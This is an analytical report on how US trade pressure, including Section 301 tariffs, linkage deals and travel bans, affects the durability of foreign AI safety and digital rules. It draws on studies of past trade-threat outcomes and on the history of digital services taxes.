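# Cross-border political pressure and the durability of national AI safety commitments

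## What counts as a national AI safety commitment, and how do other states press on it?

An AI safety commitment is a government's law, order, institution or public pledge to limit dangers from AI systems. Most date from after 2022, when the release of ChatGPT brought AI to the attention of heads of government. They range from the European Union's AI Act, a law backed by fines, to non-binding summit declarations. Many affect companies abroad, because a few companies, most of them American, build the most capable models and sell them around the world. European or Korean rules about those models therefore apply to American firms, and the US government treats them as rules about American firms.

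In an August 2025 post, President Donald Trump promised to "stand up to Countries that attack our incredible American Tech Companies". Brookings' *Donald Trump’s digital mercantilism* (2025) interprets this as a pledge to use tariffs to shield those companies from foreign regulation. The post concerned taxes and platform laws, which govern how large online services behave. AI rules are newer, so most of the evidence on whether a rule survives this kind of pressure comes from the older disputes over taxes and platform laws.

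### How hard each commitment is to undo

A legislature must vote to change a statute it has passed. To change the EU AI Act, the European Commission must propose an amendment, and both the European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree to it. The executive can change its own rules without a legislative vote. Such rules include China's interim measures on generative AI, which seven government agencies issued in 2023, and President Joe Biden's order of October 2023, which required developers of the largest models to report safety tests to the US government. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office.

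An institute's mandate is even easier to change, because a minister can redirect the institute without closing it. In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, the AI Security Institute and put more weight on crime and national security. A political pledge is the easiest to abandon, because there is no law to repeal and a government can simply stop mentioning it. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, for example, 28 countries and the EU pledged to cooperate on the risks of the most advanced AI.

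Only the first two kinds can be binding rules, meaning that they are in force, or adopted with a fixed start date, and that a government can enforce them with penalties. Even these rules are less secure than the difficulty of formally repealing them suggests. Lawmakers can change the dates a statute takes effect, officials write the guidance for applying it, and an agency may decide not to impose fines.

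### Seven outcomes and three tests of cause

Pressure can also make a rule stricter. In July 2026 the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR), which negotiates and enforces trade policy for the president, reported that some countries had responded to its tariff investigations by banning imports made with forced labor. Seven labels cover the range of outcomes.

| Label | Meaning | Example |
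|---|---|---|
| Tightened | The rule becomes stricter, or a new one appears | New bans on forced-labor imports in 2026, during the US investigations |
| Held | The rule stays in force and officials go on applying it | France's 3% digital services tax, dating from 2019 and still in place in July 2026 |
| Delayed | The start date moves back | The EU's postponement in 2026 of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems |
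| Narrowed | The rule covers less or demands less | India's decision in 2024 to end its 2% levy on foreign online sellers but keep its 6% levy on online advertising |
| Left unenforced | The text stands and officials do not apply it | Canada's halt in June 2025 to collection of a digital services tax that was still law |
| Dropped before adoption | A government withdraws its own proposal | The European Commission's withdrawal in 2025 of the proposed AI Liability Directive |
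| Repealed | The rule ceases to exist | India's abolition of the remaining 6% levy in April 2025 |

A digital services tax is a tax on the revenue that large technology firms earn from users in a country, whether or not they book profits there. A rule's status can change more than once, as the status of India's levy did, so each label applies only as of a given date. A label also doesn't show what caused the outcome. No label fits a rule that a government never proposed, or proposed in weaker form, because it expected retaliation. Any count of outcomes will miss this chilling effect because there is no earlier text to compare with a later one.

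Showing that foreign pressure caused a change takes more than showing that a foreign government complained. American officials complain about hundreds of rules, and rules change for all sorts of reasons. Three tests help to separate the cases:

- The demand came before the change.
- The change matches the demand. A government that faces a demand to scrap a tax, and simplifies the filing forms instead, has not given way.
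- Domestic causes, such as an election, a court ruling, a campaign by local industry or plain unreadiness, do not explain the change as well.

The forced-labor bans show how the tests apply. The EU already had a law against such imports when USTR opened its investigations in March 2026, so that law fails the first test. Canada and Mexico had promised bans years earlier, in the trade agreement that replaced NAFTA, so their bans resulted from an earlier round of American pressure. Another group of countries took steps toward a ban only after USTR proposed tariffs in June, according to *Forced Labor, Meet Section 301* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke. Their bans easily pass the first two tests. The main evidence on the third is USTR's own claim, and USTR has an interest in the answer.

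The third test will usually be the hardest. The companies that lobby Washington about a foreign rule also lobby the government that made it, so the foreign and domestic demands can be worded almost identically. When a change passes the first two tests but the third is inconclusive, the cause cannot be determined.

### How a Section 301 case works

Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974 lets the US Trade Representative investigate a foreign practice and respond with tariffs. In *Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974*, a Congressional Research Service study, Schwarzenberg (2020) distinguishes four kinds of conduct that the law covers. One is the denial of US rights under a trade agreement. The others are acts that burden or restrict US commerce and are "unjustifiable" (they violate US rights under international law), "discriminatory" (they treat American goods, services or investment worse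 than others) or "unreasonable". The "unreasonable" category matters most for technology rules because a practice can fall under it without breaking any international obligation, if it is otherwise unfair. "Commerce" includes services and the transfers of information that go with them, and the standard for showing harm may be less strict than under other US trade laws. On this reading, a foreign AI law that treated every developer alike could still be grounds for a case.

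The procedure runs as follows:

1. A company, union or trade association files a petition, and USTR has 45 days to decide whether to investigate. USTR can also open a case on its own initiative, as it did in 74% of cases between 1995 and 2020.
2. USTR must request consultations with the foreign government. It may put off the request for up to 90 days to strengthen the petition.
3. USTR takes written comments and holds a hearing if anyone asks for one.
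4. USTR determines whether the practice is actionable. If it is, USTR can propose a tariff, and in recent cases it has taken comments on the proposal too.
5. The tariff takes effect. USTR must review it every four years and can extend it if the American industries that benefit ask for that.

The Section 301 case against Brazil took just over a year from opening to tariff. According to Covington's *Current and Forthcoming Section 301 Trade Actions by the Trump Administration* (2026), another law firm's survey, USTR opened the case on July 15, 2025, at Trump's direction. It covered digital trade, electronic payments, ethanol, deforestation and other subjects. USTR found Brazil's conduct actionable in June 2026, proposed a 25% tariff, held a hearing and put the tariff into effect on July 22. The forced-labor cases moved much faster, taking 82 days from opening to determination and 134 days from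 opening to tariff.

The tariff need not fall on the industry in dispute. The tariff on Brazil applies to all its exports to the United States except for a list of exempt goods that includes aircraft, medicines and some farm goods. Troutman Pepper Locke note that USTR can put duties on a country's goods even if those goods have no connection to the practice under investigation. In an interview for the Chinese business outlet Yicai (冯, 2026, *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？*), the trade consultant Yan Guangpu described this as the law's most damaging feature. Yan argues that if the EU regulates American platforms, the exporters who pay may have nothing to do with technology.

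Retaliation can target services as well as goods. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* reports that, in a dispute over European digital rules, USTR pointed out that US law permits fees or restrictions on foreign services. USTR named European companies that have enjoyed open access to the American market, including SAP, DHL and the French model developer Mistral AI.

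A trade case can work without ending in a tariff. When Congress wrote the law in 1974, the Senate Finance Committee wanted it to provide negotiating leverage and insisted that the threat of retaliation be credible. Such threats have sometimes worked and sometimes failed. A government can also go ahead with its policy despite a case. In June 2026, USTR opened a case on German drug prices while Germany was considering new cost cuts, and the cuts were approved on July 10, three weeks into the investigation.

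### Linkage and the other levers

Unlike a Section 301 tariff, linkage does not require a finding about a named practice. It ties a demand on one subject to rewards or penalties in another. The stronger side imposes or threatens a penalty, such as a tariff on cars, then lists the rules it wants changed and offers to reduce the penalty in return for a written promise. Since 2025 the United States has used this approach to conclude a series of reciprocal trade agreements, which are bilateral deals that lower American tariffs in exchange for concessions.

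Under the forced-labor tariffs, one such promise usually earned a lower rate. Most partners that had a ban or had committed to adopt one paid 10%, and most others paid 12.5%. By July 2026, ten partners had agreed to enact a ban in their reciprocal trade agreements. The 2.5-percentage-point difference is small for one shipment, but it applies to most of what a country sells to its largest or second-largest customer.

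Threats can be far larger than that. In June 2026, 冯 reports, Trump threatened a 100% tariff on French champagne and wine unless France gave up its digital services tax. The threat gave French winemakers, who previously had no stake in the tax, a reason to want it gone, and they can vote in France and lobby their own ministers. Much of the force of linkage comes from giving domestic groups like this a reason to oppose the policy.

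States usually start with diplomatic lobbying, which takes the least effort. In April 2026 the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said that the US was discussing the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, with the Commission "really for the first time ever". ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), a paper from a Washington think tank that opposes the act, treats those talks as the first step and argues for using Section 301 if they fail. On July 23, 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million under the act. Greer protested the same day, in USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026), and linked the fine to the future of the Turnberry Agreement, the US–EU trade deal of 2025. A day later Trump promised a Section 301 investigation and high tariffs. Transport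 Topics' *Trump threatens EU tariffs after Google fine* noted that a new investigation would take months, and Covington's August survey still listed it only as a possibility.

Unlike tariffs, which put pressure on an economy, travel bans penalize individuals for their role in writing or enforcing a rule. The US State Department used one in December 2025 against a former EU commissioner and four campaigners over their part in regulating online speech. A travel ban requires no hearing and has very little downside for the country that imposes it.

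A state can press others by denying supplies only if it controls something they cannot soon replace, such as advanced AI chips or refined rare earths. It puts the item on a control list, requires a license for each export, and then grants, slows or refuses licenses depending on how the buyer's government behaves. In April 2025, two days after Trump announced worldwide tariffs, China began to require licenses for seven rare earth elements. China, like the United States, can therefore apply pressure this strong, though the United States has used tariffs and trade talks most openly against technology rules.

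### How Washington chooses its targets

USTR publishes an annual National Trade Estimate report, which lists foreign measures that it regards as barriers to American trade. Before each edition it invites public comments, and technology trade associations submit hundreds of pages. An entry carries no penalty, but it puts a rule on the public record as an American grievance that negotiators and the drafters of a Section 301 case can use.

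In a memorandum of February 21, 2025, Trump made foreign digital rules a priority, where before they had been one set of grievances among many. He told his administration to consider tariffs and other responses to foreign taxes, fines and regulations that fall on American technology companies. He named digital services taxes in several countries as candidates for renewed Section 301 cases, told officials to look for discriminatory rules elsewhere, and gave companies a direct channel for reporting foreign measures to USTR.

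Public Citizen, an American campaign group that opposes this policy and says so loudly, has tried to count the rules in question. Its counts measure different things:

- In 2025 Public Citizen's *Map* showed more than 100 digital policies in over 45 jurisdictions. These came from industry comments. USTR's own report on unfair trade practices, which an executive order had required just before the tariffs of April 2025, remained secret.
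- For the comments that industry sent in ahead of the 2026 National Trade Estimate, the next edition of Public Citizen's *Map* put the figure at hundreds of rules in more than 60 jurisdictions.
- After USTR published that report, a further edition of Public Citizen's *Map* found digital policies from 76 countries in it, up from 65 the year before.

Only the last of these describes what the US government itself objected to. All three include AI rules, from transparency duties to limits on real-time biometric surveillance, but none of the published totals separates these from rules on privacy, competition and tax. Public Citizen sees the government's list as a direct result of industry's demands. The overlap between the two fits that reading. For Pakistan, for example, the map matches five targeted policy areas with six industry groups that had complained about them. But the overlap would also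 appear if USTR relied on companies to tell it what foreign governments were doing, which is the purpose of the comment process. The count is good evidence of how broad the objections are, but not of how hard Washington presses on any single entry, and many entries have probably never come up in a negotiation.

### The legal limits on American tariffs

For most of 2025 Trump could announce a tariff and impose it almost at once, because he relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The Supreme Court struck those tariffs down 6–3 on February 20, 2026 (Popli 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Most of Trump's Tariffs Are Illegal*). Importers sought almost $170 billion in refunds (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Appeals Latest Legal Setback to His Tariff Regime Rollout*), and Customs was working through the claims in October. In November the government asked an appeals court to overturn the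 order that extended refunds to every importer who had paid (Law360, *CIT Can't Order Universal Tariff Refunds, Gov't Tells Fed. Circ*).

Within days of the ruling, Trump imposed a temporary 10% global tariff under Section 122 of the Trade Act. That section, which no president had used for tariffs before, allows tariffs of up to 15% for 150 days to deal with balance-of-payments deficits. The Court of International Trade ruled against the new tariff in May, by two judges to one, but the order protected only two companies and the state of Washington, according to IndustryWeek's *US Trade Court Rules Against Trump's Global 10% Tariff*. In June, the appeals court let collection continue and thought the government was likely to win, according to ABC News' *Appeals court says U.S. government can keep collecting 10% tariffs for now* (2026). The tariff expired in late July, at the end of its 150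 days. In September, the appeals court was still considering whether it was legal.

Trump said of the May ruling, "We get one ruling and we do it a different way" (Insurance Journal, *Trade Court Rules Trump Tariffs Illegal, but Issues Narrow Block*, 2026). The alternative was Section 301, which has withstood numerous legal challenges. On July 24, 2026, as the temporary tariff ended, USTR imposed the forced-labor tariffs on 60 trading partners that supply 99.4% of American imports. It had found that 54 of them had no ban on forced-labor goods and that the other six, including the EU and Canada, did not enforce theirs. For EU goods, the new tariff and the ordinary duty total 10%, unless the ordinary duty alone is higher. Trump's order treats each partner's tariff as legally separate, so that a court defeat over one would leave the other 59 in place.

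Four small businesses and 25 Democratic-led states have sued in the Court of International Trade, arguing that the tariffs go far beyond the president's authority (Knauth 2026, *US trade court probes Trump's 'forced labor' tariffs*). In late October the businesses were still pressing their case, claiming that USTR's underlying report falls short of what the statute requires (Law360, *Forced Labor Tariff Lacks Justification, Biz Group Tells Court*). A second set of cases, on excess manufacturing capacity in 16 economies including the EU, was close to a decision in August. USTR has suggested that the two sets of tariffs together will stay below the ceilings in existing trade deals. Another court challenge could follow if the new rates copy those the Supreme Court threw out, according to CSIS's *Section 301 Tariffs and China*.

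So far the courts have slowed American tariff pressure more than they have reduced it. A government that adopts a rule Washington dislikes can now expect an investigation, a comment period and some months to bargain or look for allies, whereas in 2025 it might have had only days. But a Section 301 tariff has no 150-day limit, and USTR can revive one from a suspended case. USTR has said it may use Section 301 against digital services taxes and other technology policies. None of the cases in Covington's August 2026 survey concerned an AI safety rule. The closest was the Brazil case, which included complaints about digital trade and electronic payments.

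## How often have trade threats changed another country's rules?

Researchers have been classifying the results of American trade threats since the early 1990s. In the two largest studies of Section 301 cases, the United States got at least part of what it asked for in 52% and 59% of cases. The rate was much lower when the disputed rule was a domestic regulation and the target country sold little to the United States. These averages are also a limited guide to how often pressure works, because the cases that reach a formal investigation are not typical of the times one government pressures another.

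### When it pays to yield

A government under threat has to compare two losses. If it keeps its rule, it may suffer the penalty, so its expected loss is the chance that the other side carries out the threat (p) times the cost if it does (C). If it gives up the rule, it loses whatever the rule was worth to it (V) and pays a further price for being seen to yield (D). It should yield when

p × C > V + D

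In an invented example, C is 20, V is 2 and D is 3, in any unit. If the government thinks the threat has a 30% chance of being real, its expected loss from holding out is 6, which is more than V + D, or 5, so it yields. At 20%, the expected loss is 4, so it holds out. The tipping point is 25%, so a small change in how seriously ministers take a threat can decide whether a rule survives, even when the rule's merits haven't changed.

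Linkage works by raising C while V stays the same.

The same arithmetic applies to partial retreats. Suppose the government would lose only 1.5 in value and reputation by postponing the rule for a year, and the other side would accept the delay. At p = 0.2 the government would refuse to repeal the rule, since 4 is less than 5, but would agree to postpone it, since 4 is more than 1.5. Start dates, size thresholds and exemptions can be negotiated in the same way, so delayed and narrowed rules should be much more common than repealed ones.

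A government that threatens tariffs must also weigh the harm to its own importers. *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner 2003) reviews the formal models of such threats. If both governments knew each other's intentions and could split the issue into small enough pieces, neither would impose a penalty. Washington would threaten only governments that were going to yield, and they would yield at once. In these models, threats fail when governments misjudge each other's resolve, when neither can credibly promise not to make new demands later, or when the issue cannot be divided.

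### What the Section 301 studies counted

*Reciprocity and Retaliation in U.S. Trade Policy* (Elliott and Bayard, 1994) was the first systematic attempt to answer this question. It assessed the Section 301 cases concluded between 1975 and 1993, and sorted 72 cases into successes and failures for statistical analysis. Elliott and Bayard judged the law a reasonably effective tool in the mid- and late 1980s. It had not set off major trade wars, but in most cases it had not brought American exporters large gains either. They advised the United States to take its disputes to the World Trade Organization (WTO), which was about to open.

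Elliott and Richardson (1997), in *Determinants and Effectiveness of "Aggressively Unilateral" U.S. Trade Actions*, extended the sample to 87 cases and replaced the two outcomes with four:

- 12 cases ended with no agreement.
- 30 ended with an agreement that the target never carried out or later reversed.
- 34 ended with an agreement on some of the issues.
- 11 ended with substantial agreement on all of them.

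They counted the last two groups as successes, for a total of 45 out of 87. They relied on USTR's records, press reports and interviews. They measured success against what American negotiators had wanted, so a "success" doesn't necessarily mean that a rule was removed.

Brazil, one of the group of 30, promised in 1994 to pass patent and copyright laws by set dates, but its congress missed both deadlines. Counting every signed agreement as a success would have put the American success rate at 86% instead of 52%. Counting the clauses in the reciprocal trade agreements that governments have signed since 2025 risks the same overstatement.

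Three factors predicted whether a trade threat succeeded in Elliott and Richardson's data. The first was the target's dependence on the American market, measured as its exports to the United States as a share of its national product. A country one standard deviation more dependent than average (about 7 percentage points of national product) was 13.5 percentage points more likely to give way. The second was a large American trade deficit with the target. The third and strongest was the kind of rule in dispute. Holding the other two factors constant, threats against border measures (tariffs and quotas on goods) succeeded about 44 percentage points more often than threats against subsidies, regulations, patent laws or rules on services.

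Elliott and Richardson's cross-tabulation lets one read dependence and type of rule together:

| Target's exports to the US, as a share of its national product | Border measures: US successes | All other measures: US successes |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% | 5 of 5 | 8 of 10 |
| 3% to 10% | 11 of 13 | 12 of 29 |
| Less than 3% | 4 of 9 | 5 of 21 |
| All cases | 20 of 27 | 25 of 60 |

Some of these cells contain so few cases that reclassifying one or two would shift them noticeably. Still, the range in the right-hand column is wide. Highly dependent countries made concessions on domestic rules nearly as often as on tariffs, while countries with little dependence made concessions on domestic rules about a quarter of the time.

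Large disputes ended no differently from small ones, and disputes over taxes and subsidies, which are easy to see, ended about the same way as those over opaque regulations. Public threats made no detectable difference, even when USTR published a list of the goods it would target. Elliott and Richardson suspect that publicity may have stiffened resistance. Cases that USTR opened on its own initiative had somewhat better results than those companies requested, but the difference was statistically weak.

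Elliott and Richardson's model classified 72% of the cases correctly. One case it missed was Brazil's 1989 concession on its informatics policy, which favored domestic computer makers. The model had given that outcome only a 24% chance. It also missed the 1995 dispute over Japan's market for cars and car parts, where it gave the United States an 89% chance of success. That dispute ended in an agreement with so little in it that Elliott and Richardson coded the case as a failure. Washington had threatened prohibitive tariffs on Japanese luxury cars, but the tariffs would have broken WTO rules, and Japanese negotiators correctly guessed that the United States would not impose them. In the bargaining condition, the harm threatened (C) was very large, but the probability that the United States would carry out the threat (p) was small.

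### Threats compared with tariffs actually imposed

*Constraining and supporting effects of the multilateral trading system on U.S. unilateralism* (Benavente, 2010), a working paper from the Graduate Institute in Geneva, covers most later Section 301 cases. It rates 117 cases up to 2009 on a nearly identical four-step scale. Seventeen were failures, 31 brought promises that the target did not keep, 42 were partial successes and 27 were large successes. The 69 partial and large successes make up 59% of the cases. In four of the partial successes, however, the target kept its barrier and either provided compensation or accepted retaliation that a WTO panel had authorized. This report counts those rules as having held, which lowers the success rate to 56%.

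Benavente also recorded what the United States did in each case:

| American action | Cases | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| No retaliation threatened or imposed | 73 | 43 (59%) |
| Retaliation threatened only, without a trade-panel ruling in its favor | 14 | 10 (71%) |
| Retaliation imposed without such a ruling | 18 | 6 (33%) |
| Retaliation threatened or imposed after such a ruling | 8 | 6 (75%) |
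| Compensation, or retaliation authorized by WTO arbitration | 4 | 4, by definition |

Washington imposes tariffs on governments that have already refused to move, so the third row is full of stubborn targets and rules that they value highly. Its success rate would be low even if every tariff helped a little, so the second and third rows don't establish that threats work and tariffs backfire. Benavente's regression, which adjusts for dependence, type of rule and several other factors, predicts a success rate of 62% with no threat, 61% with a threat and 37% with retaliation imposed. This narrows the question but doesn't settle it, because no control variable measures how attached a government is to its rule.

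Comparing cases with and without an explicit threat is more informative. Explicit threats made almost no difference on average, which agrees with what Elliott and Richardson found. This is probably because every Section 301 case already carries an implicit threat, since the target knows what the law allows.

The cases became rare after 2000. *Unfair Trade or Unfair Protection?* (Lincicome, Manak and Carrillo Obregon 2022), a paper from the Cato Institute, a free-trade think tank in Washington, counts 130 investigations between 1975 and 2020, only 35 of which began after the WTO opened in 1995. Trump's first administration opened six. It imposed tariffs in two, announced tariffs in two more and took no action in the other two. Only one of the four tariff cases, on China's treatment of intellectual property, led to an agreement under that administration, which resolved part of the dispute and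 left most of the tariffs in place. Four cases are too few to calculate a meaningful success rate, but they give little sign that heavier use of tariffs had made trade threats more reliable.

The same puzzle appears in the wider research on economic sanctions, most of which is about wars, weapons and human rights. According to Drezner, the standard data set, compiled by Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott, gives sanctions a success rate of 34% for 1900–1990 and 24% for those imposed after 1973. Robert Pape applied stricter criteria to the same cases and counted only 5% as successes. But only five of the 116 cases in the data set ended at the threat stage, before any sanctions were imposed, and the compilers coded four of those five as complete successes.

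Drezner turned to American threats over trade barriers, labor standards and environmental protection because these disputes are better documented. Many ended before any sanction took effect, and the target countries conceded significantly more in those cases than in the ones where sanctions were imposed. This is probably the part of the sanctions literature most relevant to technology rules, since the United States was demanding changes in domestic law and nobody was contemplating military force.

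*Success of economic sanctions threats* (Walentek, Broere and colleagues, 2021) tests three explanations of why threats work. It estimates the cost to the target from news coverage of each threat, the target's knowledge of the sender from a map of the world's formal alliances, and the political damage an empty threat would do to the sender from how democratic the sender was. Threats succeeded much more often when they would cost the target more. They also worked better than imposed sanctions when the two countries had close ties and the sender was a democracy. On this evidence, US allies are unusually likely to settle early, because they know Washington well enough to tell a serious threat from a bluff.

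Their review of earlier work also found that sanctions succeed less often as the sender adds more issues to the dispute, and that governments with a record of empty threats find it harder to get their way later. Since 2025, American negotiators have combined tariffs, digital rules, farm standards and investment pledges in the same talks. That raises C, but it also means the other government can protect one rule by giving way on another.

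### Why governments resist unilateral demands

The political harm of being seen to yield is the hardest of the four terms to measure. Pelc (2010), in *Constraining Coercion?*, studied it indirectly by comparing threats that targets were likely to regard as legitimate with threats they were not. Pelc called a threat illegitimate if the United States acted alone when it could have brought the complaint to the world trade body. In a sample of 189 American trade actions between 1975 and 2000, Pelc found that illegitimacy cut the likelihood of a concession by over 34 percent, after controlling for material pressure.

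Pelc explained the result in an article for Good Authority, a political science site. A government that gives in to a unilateral threat shows others that threats work on it, much as paying a ransom encourages more kidnappings. A government that complies with a multilateral complaint looks law-abiding, so its D is small. The United States cut off market access in about one-sixth of its Section 301 challenges and never did so through the multilateral system in those years, yet the multilateral route achieved more. Targets that resisted illegitimate measures were also 25 percent less likely to face similar ones over the next five years.

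Benavente's data show the same pattern. Until 1995, the world trade system had weak enforcement because a country that lost a case could block the ruling. The United States succeeded in 10 of the 25 disputes it took to that older system without retaliating, and in 15 of 18 under the WTO's binding procedure. Most settlements came before a panel ruled, when uncertainty about the ruling gave governments a reason to compromise. After a ruling, some governments comply and the rest have already decided not to.

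Some of this gap must reflect the choice of cases, since officials tend to file legal complaints when they have strong ones. By Pelc's definition, a unilateral threat against a rule isn't illegitimate if no multilateral procedure covers that rule, as may be the case for newer subjects, and the 34 percent penalty then does not apply. It is debatable whether existing WTO agreements cover a given AI safety rule, and whether foreign governments would care about the distinction.

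The advice to resist may also be out of date. It comes from a period when USTR picked its targets one at a time and could leave a country alone if it resisted. The forced-labor tariffs of July 2026 hit 60 partners at once. A reputation for resisting is worth less if countries face tariffs regardless, although it might still affect which rules Washington tries to change.

### The cases that nobody records

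Every rate so far is a share of recorded cases. A dispute is recorded only if a company complains, USTR takes up the complaint, and the foreign government has not already given way. Researchers call the resulting distortion a selection effect.

Drezner argues that successful threats often go uncounted because governments that can yield easily do so early, often in private, and both sides may prefer to keep it quiet. For example, one standard list contained five Russian uses of economic sanctions in the 1990s, with a 40% success rate. Drezner also counted threats and found 39 cases over the same period, 59% of which had worked.

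Elliott and Richardson agree that the record omits governments that gave way before a formal case began, but they doubt that anyone can say which way the overall bias runs. Companies and officials never start the cases they expect to lose, so the record also omits failures. Suppose that 100 governments each have a rule Washington dislikes, that 50 of the disputes become formal cases, and that 25 of those succeed. The recorded success rate is 50%, whatever happened in the other 50 disputes. If 40 of those governments gave way after a phone call and 10 were too determined to be worth challenging, the true rate is 65%. If 10 gave way and 40 were too determined, it is 35%.

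Elliott and Richardson borrow an argument from the study of lawsuits that gives a reason to expect a recorded success rate near one half, however strong the pressure is. When both sides can see who will win, the weaker one settles or never sues, so most trials are close calls. A success rate of 52% may reflect which disputes reach USTR as much as the power of American tariffs.

Elliott and Richardson recovered a few cases in which pressure was applied before any formal investigation. Between 1980 and 1990, companies filed 28 petitions that USTR never formally accepted. For six of these, Elliott and Richardson found evidence that negotiators had used the prospect of an investigation as leverage, and enough information to judge the result. They added agreements that South Korea and Taiwan had made in 1989 to stay off a new American list of priority targets. Both governments gave way before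 any case existed, as the theory of selection predicts, but Elliott and Richardson coded both agreements as failures because neither government kept its promises. Governments can yield early to buy time, so some of the early concessions missing from the record were probably not kept either.

In the extreme case, a trade threat keeps a government from ever proposing a rule. A WTO panel recognized this problem in a case that European countries brought against Section 301 itself. Its report, adopted in January 2000, warned that a law reserving the right to act unilaterally could be an "ongoing threat" with a "chilling effect" on other members and on markets. The panel let the law stand because the United States had committed to go through WTO procedures first. It added that its finding would no longer hold if the United States abandoned that commitment, which Lincicome and colleagues argue the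 first Trump administration did.

### A count of digital rules before and after February 2025

Trade threats that deter governments from proposing rules leave no cases to count, but they might reduce the number of new rules. In *Is US Pressure Against Foreign Digital Policy Working?*, Giardini (2025) looked for such a drop in the Digital Policy Alert, a database that logs government action on digital policy around the world. He compared the eight months before Trump's February 2025 memorandum on foreign digital rules with the eight months after it. The number of entries fell by only about 4%, from 2,428 to 2,328.

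The mix of entries changed more. Entries on direct taxes, the category that includes digital services taxes, fell by more than half. Restrictions on sending data abroad fell by roughly a quarter, and conditions on transfers and local storage requirements had similar drops. Within that group, binding rules and enforcement actions declined more than non-binding guidance. Giardini described the effect on AI rules as limited.

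These are the subjects that American officials complained about most, so the pattern passes a rough version of the test that a change should match the demand. Giardini writes of an emerging chilling effect, but also says that the comparison does not infer causality, and the second statement is the one to hold on to. Several other explanations would produce the same numbers:

- The two windows cover different parts of the year, and parliaments and budgets follow calendars.
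- Some governments, India among them, were already retreating before the memorandum.
- A database of this kind fills up over time, so the most recent months may look emptier than they were.
- A count gives the same weight to a minor consultation and a major statute.

The published totals also lack a comparison group. If American pressure caused the fall, it should be steeper in countries that depend heavily on the American market, and steeper for rules that hit American firms than for similar rules that don't. Both comparisons are possible in principle, but the totals include neither. They do rule out a general collapse of digital regulation in the first eight months, because governments kept making rules at nearly the same pace and the shortfall was in a few areas.

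### What carries over to AI safety rules

AI safety rules are domestic regulation, since a duty to test a model or report an incident doesn't operate at the border. The relevant figures are therefore in the right-hand column of Elliott and Richardson's table, where the United States succeeded in 25 of 60 cases. Its success rate varied greatly with how much the other country depended on exports to the United States. The EU's goods exports to the United States are roughly 3% of its economic output, around the line between the bottom two groups, where the United States succeeded in 24% and 41% of cases. Canada and Mexico are far above 10%, in the group where countries conceded at least in part in eight of ten cases over domestic rules.

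Three of the older disputes concerned safety standards, and they are closer to AI rules than most of the sample:

- The United States objected to the European Community's hygiene standards for meatpacking plants. The two sides settled in 1992 by agreeing to treat differing standards as equivalent, which Elliott and Richardson coded as a partial success.
- South Korea's shelf-life limits for meat led to a compromise in 1995, within days of a deadline Washington had set for asking for a WTO panel.
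- The European ban on beef from hormone-treated cattle did not give way, and Benavente lists that case as a failure.

A few food disputes are weak evidence, but the difference between them fits the theory. Governments can compromise over how to meet a standard by accepting each other's methods, but a ban is harder to compromise on. Most AI safety duties resemble the meatpacking standards, and the equivalent concession would be to accept an American company's own tests, or an American agency's, as proof of compliance. The rule's text could then stay the same while its practical effect came to depend on what another country required.

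Trade threats may succeed at a higher rate now than in the past. Under Section 301, a penalty is supposed to match the harm to American commerce, which kept penalties modest in most of the older cases. Tariffs since 2025 have covered most of what a country sells to the United States, regardless of how much the disputed rule is worth. The United States is also more likely to carry out a threat than it was when Japan could treat threatened tariffs on luxury cars as a bluff. On the other hand, the older cases mostly began with an exporter who wanted a specific market opened, and negotiators could check whether it had been. A demand to make AI regulation less burdensome is vaguer, so a government can satisfy it with a delay or some simplification and keep most of the rule.

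V may be the weakest term for AI safety rules, because a government weighing a threat counts only what the rule is worth to its own country and its own political standing. If a safety test in one country makes a model less dangerous everywhere, most of the benefit goes to people abroad, while the harm from the tariff falls entirely at home. Even a well-informed government might then give up a rule when keeping it would be better for the world as a whole. A serious accident could raise V quickly, but until one happens, ministers can estimate the tariff's cost more easily than they can a danger to which they can't attach a figure.

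## What happened to digital services taxes under tariff threats?

Seven governments were already collecting digital services taxes when the United States threatened them with tariffs between 2019 and 2021. Six have kept the tax. Three other governments came under pressure before their taxes had raised any money. Canada and Pakistan gave up collecting, and Brazil held back its bill. Washington has threatened tariffs over these taxes more openly than over any other technology rule, so they offer the clearest record of which rules survive such threats.

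### Why countries adopted the taxes, and why Washington objects

Under the usual international rules, a country can tax only the profits that a foreign company earns from physical activity on its territory. The British government's *Digital services tax review report* treats this as the underlying problem, because a search engine or social network can earn a great deal from a country's users with few staff there. According to TaxWatch (2025), a British group that investigates corporate tax avoidance, the UK and around 30 other countries have responded over the past decade with taxes on revenue. A company can't easily avoid such a tax by shifting profits on paper to a low-tax country, because the tax depends on where its users are.

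A revenue tax doesn't account for a company's expenses, so a 3% tax takes a tenth of the profit of a company with a 30% margin and more than half the profit of one with a 5% margin. Even governments that levy these taxes have mostly described them as a stopgap.

The main American complaint is that these taxes fall mostly on American companies. Almost all the companies that owe the British tax are American, and The Spectator's *Will Britain back down on the digital services tax?* (2026) gives this as the reason the White House considers it discriminatory. A government can exempt nearly all its own companies without mentioning nationality by setting a high enough revenue threshold. Defenders reply that the thresholds are based on size, so a large local company would pay too, and that big technology firms often pay a lower tax rate than ordinary shops.

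The United States judges whether a digital services tax is discriminatory by who ends up paying it, while the countries that impose these taxes judge by what the law says. The American case is stronger against India and Pakistan, whose taxes applied only to foreign companies, than against Canada, whose law covered Canadian and foreign companies alike.

### The first round ended in a truce

The first Trump administration investigated eleven digital services taxes or proposals under Section 301. It started with France in 2019 and that December proposed duties of up to 100% on French goods, including sparkling wine. In July 2020 it settled on a 25% duty on French cosmetics and handbags but suspended it. In June 2021 the Biden administration announced tariffs on selected goods from Austria, India, Italy, Spain, Turkey and the United Kingdom and immediately suspended them. USTR closed the other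 four cases, on Brazil, the Czech Republic, Indonesia and the EU, because none had adopted a tax.

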